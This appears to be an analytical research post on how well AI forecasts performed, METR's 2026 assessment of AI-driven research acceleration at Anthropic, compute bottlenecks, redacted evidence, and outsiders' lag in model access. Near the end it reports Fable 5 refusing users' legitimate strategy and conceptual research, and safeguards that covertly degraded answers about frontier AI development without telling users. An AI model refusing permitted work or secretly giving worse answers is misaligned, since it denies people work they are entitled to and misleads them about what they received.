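Other forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's biology panel expected models to match a team of virologists about five years later than they did. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. She had started from the trend since 2019, which implied slightly less than 20 hours, and added a few hours because growth might have sped up. By 5 March, after the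 result for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. METR could then reliably measure horizons only up to 16 hours, so without new tasks nobody could have distinguished a 24-hour horizon from a 60-hour one.

The yearly State of AI Report has the longest public record of such forecasts. It grades 33 of its own 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong, which is a score of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly correct ones. It's hard to tell how good that is because the predictions don't include probabilities, and 48% would be excellent for unlikely events but poor for near-certain ones.

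The forecasters graded themselves in all of these cases except the biology panel. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* is an improvement because it covers a whole survey run by another group, AI Digest, but AI Digest and the AI Futures Project helped write it. Self-grading still has some value. The AI Futures Project published its predictions and verdicts in a spreadsheet, and Cotra and the scenario's writers both reported errors that made them look bad. But a forecaster who can choose between reporting 65% and 84% has some control over how accurate the forecasts appear.

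A forecast can also be right about a benchmark but wrong about how AI performs in practice. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend and *AI 2027* with data that OpenAI and Google released about how AI performs on their own work. Naam finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in that work than the forecasts imply. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than in either forecast.

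Naam's comparison shows that extending METR's trend line is a bad way to predict the length of tasks AI can do inside a company. It doesn't show that METR mismeasured anything, since METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while real research is messier. Outsiders could make this comparison only because two companies published internal data. Anthropic hadn't released comparable detail, so Naam had hardly any data from it, and the pattern might not hold there.

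### Do developers' employees forecast better?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test, in which developers' staff and outsiders answer the same forecasting questions and both groups are scored once the outcomes are known. The available cases differ in their questions, dates and graders.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, wrote an earlier scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, before he had worked at a frontier developer. *Introducing AI 2027* calls it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years, though that post announces his next scenario and so isn't a neutral source. OpenAI hired him a year after he wrote it. While he worked there, he was limited in what he could say publicly about the future, and the promised sequel didn't appear until after he had left. This makes it hard to compare outsiders' forecasts with insiders', because the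 employees who know the most may be the least free to publish forecasts that others can check.

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in 2024, soon after leaving OpenAI, and predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* grades eight of his main predictions. Three were on track, one was clearly wrong, two were open and two were too early to grade. The wrong one, that open-source models would fade, was about other companies, where inside knowledge of OpenAI would have helped him least. With only one clear miss and no predictions yet confirmed, the scorecard can't show whether his time at OpenAI made him a better forecaster than Kokotajlo had been without it.

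People with internal information seem to have been closer than outsiders on how much AI was speeding up research during 2026. thezvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 times or more. METR, which Anthropic allowed to see internal evidence, then estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that progress was about twice as fast as the historical rate. But Greenblatt was making a forecast, while Anthropic was describing its own present situation, and the two higher figures aren't independent because METR relied on Anthropic's evidence. METR also didn't rule out a pace as low as 1.3 times the historical rate, and it attributed only part of the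 increase to AI.

Insiders' clearest advantage is that they see new models first. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had continued at its old rate apart from one jump at Claude Mythos, but that argument fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. If a developer's best internal model is four months ahead of its best public one, and the time horizon doubles every 131 days, the developer's staff can see almost one doubling that outsiders can't. That is nearly enough to answer a question about the next four months. The 167-hour forecast depends on five doublings, so they would still have to guess the other four.

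The AI Futures Project shows how much a forecast can move when internal information comes out. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that by the end of 2028 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expected this in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down. They called the AI-driven acceleration "very unexpected" and calculated it to be five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which they had found too fast in February. The two findings are compatible because the February grades covered many predictions about 2025, while the November comparison covers one quantity in late 2026.

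The new forecast shows that internal information changes forecasters' minds, but not yet that it makes forecasts more accurate, because the forecast hasn't resolved. Naam used OpenAI's and Google's internal data to argue that forecasts were too fast, while the AI Futures Project used METR's findings about Anthropic to make its own forecast faster. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind the AI Futures Project's change, so outsiders can't check it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who wrote that METR's report "is missing too much".

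Access doesn't produce agreement, either. Sarma and colleagues observe that people in the same organization often draw very different conclusions about timelines from the same data. They also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the companies they forecast, which need to sell products and impress investors. But they think frontier developers are best placed to track what share of AI research is done by AI, and that outsiders inferring it from indirect signs would be far less reliable.

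A proper comparison of forecasts by developers' staff and by outsiders would be cheap to run. An independent group could write questions about AI progress, such as the highest score on a named benchmark or the share of research tasks that AI completes without help, and ask both staff and outsiders on the same day. Staff could submit sealed answers, so that nobody learned about unreleased models before the questions resolved. Some questions should resolve in three months and others in two years, because seeing the next model early helps much more with the three-month questions.

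## Which questions of strategy turn on facts inside the developers?

Forecasts are mostly useful to people who have to choose between plans. Strategy research compares plans under different assumptions about how AI develops. A strategist might ask which verification method governments should fund first, or whether one company should slow down if its rivals won't.

For a question like this, a strategist can take an uncertain fact, vary it across its plausible range, and see whether the best choice changes. Suppose that at the pace of 2024 and 2025, AI would have taken eight years to reach some dangerous level, and governments want to be able to verify limits on training before then. They could set up a registry of AI chips, which Scher and Thiergart thought possible in under a year. Or they could rely on security functions built into the chips, which may take five and a half to eight years.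 The eight years to the dangerous level are invented, but the range of paces in this table is METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026:

| Pace compared with 2024–25 | Years to the dangerous level | Registry | Built-in functions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 times | 6.2 | In time | In time if all goes well |
| 2 times | 4.0 | In time | Too late |
| 3 times | 2.7 | In time | Too late |

The registry is ready in time in every row, so outsiders can recommend it without knowing which pace is right. The advice on built-in functions changes at a pace of about 1.45 (8 ÷ 5.5). Above that pace, they come too late even on the fastest schedule. How much the pace matters also depends on the other numbers in the problem. If the dangerous level had been only four years away at the old pace, the built-in functions would be late in every row, and the strategist wouldn't need to know which pace is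 right.

AI research acceleration, the speedup in AI progress that comes from AI systems helping with the research, affects many plans in this way. It is also hard to see from outside because most of the research happens within a few companies.

### Does scarce compute hold back automated research?

AI research needs labour to design, program and interpret experiments, and computing power to run them. AI systems can add a great deal of labour, but researchers disagree about how much this helps if the number of chips stays the same.

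One side expects chips to be a bottleneck, because a team with ten times as many ideas can't test ten times as many on the same chips. Some methods that work in small models also fail in large ones, so researchers eventually have to test them on large models. The other side replies that extra labour makes better use of the chips, because researchers with more time can choose more informative experiments, find bugs before they waste a run, and write faster code.

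Economists describe this kind of disagreement with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A standard production function with equal weights on the two inputs is:

output = [½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Labour, compute and output all start at 1. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and ten times the labour with the same compute gives 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8 times the output. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of labour × compute. The results for different amounts of labour are:

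| Elasticity σ | Labour × 3 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 30 | None |

The elasticity hardly affects the speed of research when labour triples, but when labour increases a hundredfold, it determines whether research runs twice as fast or thirty times as fast. Data from the early stages of automation may therefore be a poor guide to the later ones.

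The answer also affects how much governments could achieve by limiting compute. If σ is 0.5, freezing a company's compute would keep its research output from doubling, however many AI researchers it employed. If σ is 2, research could still accelerate a lot under the freeze, and preventing that would require another kind of rule.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from public data on labour and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour and compute came out as substitutes (σ above 1) in their first model, but as complements (σ below 1) in their second, which allowed for the growing size of the most advanced models. They could not determine from the public data which model was right. Developers are better placed to find out, since each knows how many people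 worked on a project, how much compute it used for experiments, and what it produced.

Another question is whether acceleration would sustain itself. Faster research produces better AI, which can do more of the research, but discoveries tend to get harder as the easy ones run out. If they get harder quickly enough, each round of improvement adds less than the one before and the process fades. METR lists a July 2026 commentary by Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on a new paper that models this feedback. A model can show which values of the elasticity and of diminishing returns would lead to runaway growth, but the actual values still have to be measured.

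### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR began its assessment of Anthropic thinking that a clear acceleration in progress would be surprising. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's summary, diminishing returns and the dependence on compute mean that progress could probably speed up a lot only if some other input grew remarkably fast.

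METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they put in the time of about two and a half full-time employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. thezvi reproduces METR's summary of what it saw. Most of it falls under one of these questions:

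| Question | Data that METR saw |
| --- | --- |
| Has progress sped up? | Benchmark scores of unreleased models |
| Could more chips or staff explain it? | Training compute; headcount, and which staff contributed to which advances |
| How much is due to AI? | Staff surveys; amount of code written; spending on AI agents; documents on research that AI did by itself |
| Will something slow it down? | Records of how efficiently Anthropic used algorithms, data and compute |

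METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, though not about particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic turned down a small number of its requests for data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It based this mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's comparison that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the previous two.

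The figure of 1.9 depends heavily on the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. If the first explanation is right, 1.9 would overstate the acceleration. In a hypothetical case, an index that rose by 10 points a year before and 19 afterwards gives a ratio of 1.9, but if the true earlier rate was 13.6, the ratio is 1.4.

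METR's estimate of the acceleration is 1.9 times, compared with 1.7 in Anthropic's earlier system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had finished training three of these, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October. The difference of 0.2 is small compared with the width of METR's interval.

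METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, so a strategist who tracked only the size of training runs would have missed it. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, while other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. The 80% figure is much less certain than the growth of the index, since nobody can observe how Anthropic would have done without AI.

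### The compute dispute after METR's report

One can put METR's central figures into the production function. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes it about 1.8 times as fast. This treats the speed of progress as if it were research output, which is a simplification, and it takes compute as fixed, although Anthropic's was growing. The amount of labour that AI must have added then depends on the elasticity:

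| Elasticity σ | Labour needed for 1.8 times the output | Output after another tenfold increase in labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | × 9 | 2.0 |
| 1 | × 3.2 | 5.7 |
| 2 | × 2.8 | 10 |

The same observed speed-up could therefore mean that acceleration is nearly over or that it has barely started. To tell which, a strategist would have to know how much effective labour AI had added at Anthropic.

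In informal polls on the company's Slack, Anthropic staff using its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. In the formula, 12 times the labour gives 1.8, 3.5 or 5.0 times the output, depending on which of the three elasticities is used. The polls fit METR's estimate if compute is a severe bottleneck or if staff exaggerate, and METR had good reason to suspect exaggeration. METR called the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's.

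METR looked directly for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, and compute for training and experiments, and saw no evidence of one that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This counts somewhat against the lowest elasticity. But METR wasn't confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis from the public version, so outsiders got an estimate of the current pace but little help with the dispute about what happens next.

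There are other reasons to doubt the estimate. The index covers tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR's own team disagreed about some of the evidence. METR also said the figure might be too low, because some growth rates had risen further very recently and the index had sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world effects.

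AI was still mostly assisting people. METR said, in an Associated Press report carried by KSL, that AI couldn't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers described signs that this could change soon. If it does, the amount of research labour would no longer depend on how many assistants one person can direct, and extrapolating from the current figure would be even less reliable.

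The range from 1.3 to 3 is wide enough to matter for actual proposals. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the industry to improve its models more slowly. If a company agreed to halve its pace from 1.3 times the 2024 and 2025 rate, it would slow to 0.65 times that rate, but if it started from 3 times, it would still be going 1.5 times as fast as in those years. An agreement would have to name a target pace, and somebody would have to measure it.

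### What the August report left out

Anthropic had published its own account of the acceleration in its August 2026 risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR read both the public report and a private version, and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

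*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

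The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it didn't show how close the estimate was to two, and a reader could equally have taken it to mean 1.3. In the chip registry example, the advice on built-in security functions reverses at 1.45. A strategist with only the public statement couldn't have known whether Anthropic's estimate was above or below that point, though one more number in the report would have made this clear.

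The omission also affected how people could judge Anthropic's safety commitments. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. The conclusion about risk holds across the range, so METR could accept it without settling the exact pace, but whether the models had crossed the threshold depended on that pace.

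Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning either. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that the report had been redacted, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal.

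Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his explanation that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive facts and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. This is a strong argument for hiding a new training method, but a weaker one for hiding a rough total, such as how much of Anthropic's experiment compute is fully booked, because that figure would help a strategist a lot and a rival much less.

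McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed of progress "in the coming weeks". It could fill some of the gaps, but it would draw on much of the same internal data as METR's, so agreement between the two would be weaker confirmation than matching figures from a second company.

### What outsiders had estimated

Before METR's assessment came out, outsiders had tried several ways to estimate AI's effect on research. Greenblatt's forecast for 2026, which thezvi recalls as 1.15 to 1.3 times, now looks too low, though its upper end meets the bottom of METR's range. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered a claim that AI had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. Taken literally, this means AI helps as much as if every employee did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking.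 The post's author thought this very unlikely and wrote that believing it would mean expecting advanced AI much sooner.

The author was right to separate one person's productivity from the company's progress. If the staff's 12-fold figure from October were accurate and compute mattered little, Anthropic's progress should have sped up far more than METR found.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, used one published number to estimate how much researchers' output had risen. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa first assumed that the new code was as good as the old. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between coding and a researcher's other work, not between labour and compute. If σ is 1 and researchers used to spend half their time on coding, producing eight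 times the code and no more of anything else multiplies a researcher's output by √8, or about 2.8. Kwa found that changing σ made little difference to the estimate, because a given rise in code can come either from a huge speed-up in coding that people use sparingly or from a smaller one that they use all the time.

He then discussed a way to estimate the overall speed of research from a researcher's output. If labour has a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45, a 2.8-fold increase in labour speeds up research by a factor of 2.8^0.55, or just under 1.8. METR's central figures for AI's contribution give about the same number four months later.

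The match is partly luck. AI systems tend to write longer code than people do, and people are tempted to produce things they don't need when code takes little effort to write. If AI code is one and a half times as long for the same job, and half of it is barely useful, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 2.7-fold. A researcher's output is then 1.6 times the old level, and research as a whole runs 1.3 times as fast. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's conclusion. Someone with access to the code could measure how much longer it is and how much of it is useful.

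Experiments and surveys outside the companies had other problems. METR (2026) reported in February that its trial of how much AI speeds up programmers had become unreliable. More programmers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too small. Cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour had also changed who volunteered, and task times were hard to measure when a programmer ran several AI agents at once.

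In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how AI had changed their work. The median answer was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and three times as fast. METR expected the speed figure to be higher, because people who work faster spend some of the time they save on tasks that weren't worth doing before.

Epoch AI used public scores to study capability instead of productivity. Three of its four measures gave strong evidence that progress had sped up compared with a steady trend since 2023. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, improved two to three times as fast as other models. Outsiders can therefore detect acceleration without help, but the reasoning models' faster improvement suggests a cause other than AI doing research. Only someone who knows how a company's researchers spend their time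 can work out how much each cause contributed.

These figures are easy to confuse, because all of them come as a number of times:

| Quantity | Estimate | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of AI progress in 2026 | 1.15–1.3 | An outsider's forecast |
| Value of survey respondents' work, early 2026 | 1.4–2 | Self-reports |
| Output of an Anthropic researcher, mid-2026 | Over 2 | A published figure for code |
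| Speed of Anthropic's research, August 2026 | Under 2 | Anthropic's public statement |
| Productivity of Anthropic's staff, October 2026 | About 12 | Informal polls |
| Growth of Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 | Internal and public scores |

Only the first, fifth and last rows look badly inconsistent, and the fifth measures something different from the other two. Anyone using these numbers to choose between plans should first check which ones each plan depends on. The speed of progress matters for a plan that depends on how soon AI reaches a dangerous level, while the effect on programmers' work matters for a plan to retrain them.

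### Do insiders know things they can't write down?

Some people argue that outsiders couldn't interpret a developer's internal data as well as its staff can, even if they had all of it. The staff have tacit knowledge, which people learn from practice and can't fully put into words. Somebody who has watched dozens of training runs may recognize whether a disappointing result comes from a bug or a real limit, and may know which benchmark gains carry over to useful work. On this view, a strategist who has never worked at a frontier developer will misread the evidence.

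METR's experience gives the argument some support. Its view of the bottlenecks kept changing as it learned more, as one would expect if the data gave a misleading first impression. It relied a lot on two of the company's employees, whom it considered the best informed there about measuring acceleration. Staff also use AI in ways outsiders can't. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, has claimed that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do. Someone who knows only the public product might underestimate what the same model can do inside the company.

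But people with this experience still disagree. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. McCandlish said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. If tacit knowledge settled the question, the people with the most of it should be more certain and agree more.

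Experience can also mislead. In METR's earlier trial, programmers judging their own work believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes this error partly to inexperience with AI, which isn't a problem for Anthropic's staff, but their 12-fold estimate is also an impression of their own productivity.

Anthropic's official forecast is another test of insiders' judgement. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic telling the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI systems by late 2026 or early 2027 to match or exceed the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The post was sceptical. In October 2026, AI still couldn't do the most important parts of Anthropic's own model training by itself, which suggests the forecast was too early, although its window hadn't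 closed. Insiders seem to have been too optimistic about one question, while Greenblatt, an outsider, was too cautious about another, so neither position guarantees good judgement.

Tacit knowledge probably helps most with narrow questions, such as why a training run failed or whether a proposed experiment is feasible. Broader questions also depend more on things a developer's staff have no special experience of, such as how governments and rival companies will react. A strategist can handle some of the remaining uncertainty by making the advice conditional. For example, an outsider can work out and publish the advice that built-in security functions should be funded as the main plan only if progress is less than 1.45 times as fast as in 2024 and 2025. Someone who has seen a company's internal figures can then say whether its progress is above or below that threshold, without revealing how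 the company achieved it.

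## Does research that tests no model still need the best models as tools?

Besides knowing more than outsiders, developers' staff may be able to do their research with stronger models. A strategist who never tests a model might still use one to find sources, check a calculation, look for holes in an argument or draft a report. If insiders have a much better assistant, outsiders could fall behind even on questions they can answer from public sources.

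Nardo made this argument in mid-2026 in *Model access for third-parties*, which is mostly about use access. Nardo expected public models to lag the best internal ones by three to six months, and argued that the same lag matters more as AI progress accelerates. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* makes a similar point about inside information, since two months of it could cover far more progress in a fast period than in a slow one.

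### A projection of the gap

Nardo illustrated the argument with figures from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. They give the uplift from AI in software research and development, as a multiple of working without it:

| Date | Insiders | Outsiders three months behind | Outsiders six months behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2028 | 2.8 | 2 (a guess) | 1.5 (a guess) |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 |
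| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 |

With a three-month lag, insiders' uplift is 1.4 times that of outsiders in June 2028, 9 times in February 2029 and 20 times in May 2029. The gap widens only because of the model's assumption that the growth rate itself rises. If uplift doubled every six months, the ratio would stay at about 1.4.

This is a projection, and nobody has measured anything like the last two rows. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was that the speed of progress had about doubled, from all causes. The AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts earlier, so the dates are also outdated.

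Nardo expects the table to overstate the gap, because outsiders would use AI for work that it speeds up less than software. One can get a rough idea of how much this matters by assuming that AI makes a share s of the work u times as fast and doesn't affect the rest:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − s) + s ÷ u]

Taking 84 and 9 from the February 2029 row as values of u gives:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Insiders | Outsiders three months behind | Ratio |
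| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 95% | 16 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 84 | 9 | 9.3 |

A strategist who spends half the week interviewing officials and waiting for reviewers would lose very little by using the older model. SaferAI's ransomware survey had to wait for nine human experts, and a better model wouldn't have made them reply sooner. But the formula counts only the time a better model saves. A model that finds a flaw in an argument that the older one would have missed is worth more than that time.

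### Five ways to fall behind

Nardo lists five mechanisms that could create a gap, starting with the one expected to be most severe:

1. Non-release. The developer never sells its best models, or sells them only to selected partners.
2. Delayed release. Outsiders get each model months after the developer's staff.
3. Safeguards. The public version refuses requests that the internal version would answer.
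4. Cost and rate limits. Outsiders can't afford to use the model as heavily as insiders do, or the developer doesn't let them.
5. Elicitation techniques. Insiders can fine-tune the model for their own tasks.

Nardo expected delays to grow as governments became more involved in releases. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US government imposed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

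According to Aliyeva's *US shared secret AI tech with Britain*, the US government reportedly told OpenAI and Anthropic in late September to withhold their latest models from Britain's AI Security Institute, then reversed the decision. The order concerned access to study the models, but a government could restrict access to use them as research tools in the same way. By contrast, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a "trusted partner" program that gives member companies the most advanced models before the public gets them.

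An outside research group would find it hard to prepare for these decisions. Project Glasswing, the program through which Anthropic first shared its Mythos models, chose organizations that run critical software, so a policy institute with excellent security wouldn't have qualified. Nardo had expected good security to be the main condition for early access.

Cost is a much smaller problem for the kinds of research discussed here. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September announcement of Fable 5's successor, lists a price of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. At that price, a strategist would pay $45 to have the model read 200 papers of 20,000 tokens each and write 100,000 tokens of notes. Running thousands of agents for weeks would cost far more, and prices may rise. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing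 much faster than supply. Nardo thought donors could cover the higher prices, perhaps with billions of dollars, as long as developers were willing to sell.

Nardo expected the fifth mechanism to matter least, because a model that developers have tuned for their own tasks should also do well on most of the outsiders' tasks. Policy and conceptual research might be exceptions, but access to fine-tuning probably wouldn't fix that. Nardo suggests that outsiders instead build tests of this kind of work for developers to train on. In November, METR found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which suggests that such tests would be useful but hard to build.

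### Fable's safeguards and strategy research

Nardo didn't expect safeguards to contribute much to the gap, and hadn't seen outside safety researchers complain that refusals were blocking their work. Several then complained in the comments. A researcher at Forethought, the nonprofit behind *AI-Enabled Coups*, wrote that Fable blocked their strategy and conceptual work "reasonably often" in about five days of use, even though they had only been reviewing documents and thinking questions through. They suspected that the biology safeguards caused some of the blocks, but not all.

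The safeguard blocked another commenter's question about a Forethought paper on AI improving itself. The commenter had asked about the paper's claim that the human brain is undertrained by the standards used for language models. Someone who tried to reproduce the block found that Fable explained the paper without trouble and triggered the safeguard only when it began writing about spiking neural networks, which imitate biological neurons.

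The people who reported no trouble were doing technical work. One kept their wording as neutral as possible and used about two million tokens for interpretability research on small models without being blocked. Another person had called Fable unusable for anything involving pretraining, but then checked and found they had tried fewer prompts than they remembered. They had stopped partly because they worried that Fable was secretly giving them worse answers.

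That worry had a basis in Fable's system card, which described safeguards that would weaken the model's answers about frontier AI development without telling the user, according to Goldman (2026), *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After a day of protest, Anthropic apologized and promised to make them visible. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, requests about frontier AI development would now go openly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

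These user reports are all anecdotes from people who chose to comment, and nobody counted how often strategy researchers were blocked. Anthropic said, in a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, that more than 95% of Fable sessions never switched to the older model. But that figure covers all users, so it is a poor guide to how often the switch happens to someone who asks about epidemics and AI training all day.

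Refusals can affect a model's scores on some tasks much more than on others. In a test by the company Vals AI, described in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Opus 4.8 answered when Fable refused. When Vals AI counted those refusals as failures instead, Fable's overall score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%.

Anthropic has since relaxed some of the safeguards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked, and that an update on 7 August cut biology-related switches by about 85% in its own tests. Anthropic said in September that users of its coding tool would see about 60% fewer interventions by the cybersecurity safeguards with Fable 5.1. The Forethought researcher's complaint predates both changes, so it may overstate the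 problem today.

The remaining blocks still matter to people who model threats. Fable 5.1 sends questions about life-science research and writing exploits to weaker models, and these topics are central to threat models of epidemics and computer worms. Anthropic's special access programs cover cybersecurity and the life sciences, but its September announcement doesn't mention a similar program for people who study AI research or any change to the safeguard on frontier AI development. Someone studying AI research acceleration may therefore still trigger that safeguard.

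### Will developers keep their best models to themselves?

Nardo thought it more likely than not that developers would withhold AI systems that outperform human researchers until they had built superintelligence. Many AI researchers had similar expectations a year earlier. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from frontier developers, universities and other organizations in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who answered clearly, half expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, 20% expected public release, and the others thought it would depend on the company or on government intervention. The abstract reports that 17 of the 25 made a looser prediction, that companies or governments would increasingly reserve such systems for internal use.

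The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that selling such a model would help competitors. In 10, the researcher pointed to scarce compute, since chips that serve customers can't also run a company's own research. One suggested that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. But financial pressure to release also came up in 10 interviews. A startup founder said developers have to keep raising money from investors, who want to see revenue grow.

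These numbers describe opinions in a small sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some of them through personal contacts, and used an AI model to classify the answers. The interviewees generally used "internal" to mean withheld from the public, not necessarily from government agencies, so the prediction could come true even if a developer shared its models with selected outsiders.

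A commenter on Nardo's post also raised the financial objection, asking how developers could keep growing without selling better models. Nardo replied that revenue might keep growing as more customers adopted Mythos-level models, and that developers could demonstrate newer ones privately to investors. But Nardo put the chance that Mythos-level models would be the last on general sale at "maybe 10%". Anthropic has since put Fable 5.1 on general sale, which fits the commenter's view. But Anthropic still had newer, unreleased models in October, so the gap remains.

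Commercial pressure can also loosen safeguards. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions.

### Open models as a fallback

An outsider can always use open-weight models, which anyone can download. Their developers can't withdraw them, and users don't have to go through a filter on a company's server. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag had widened slightly since October 2025.

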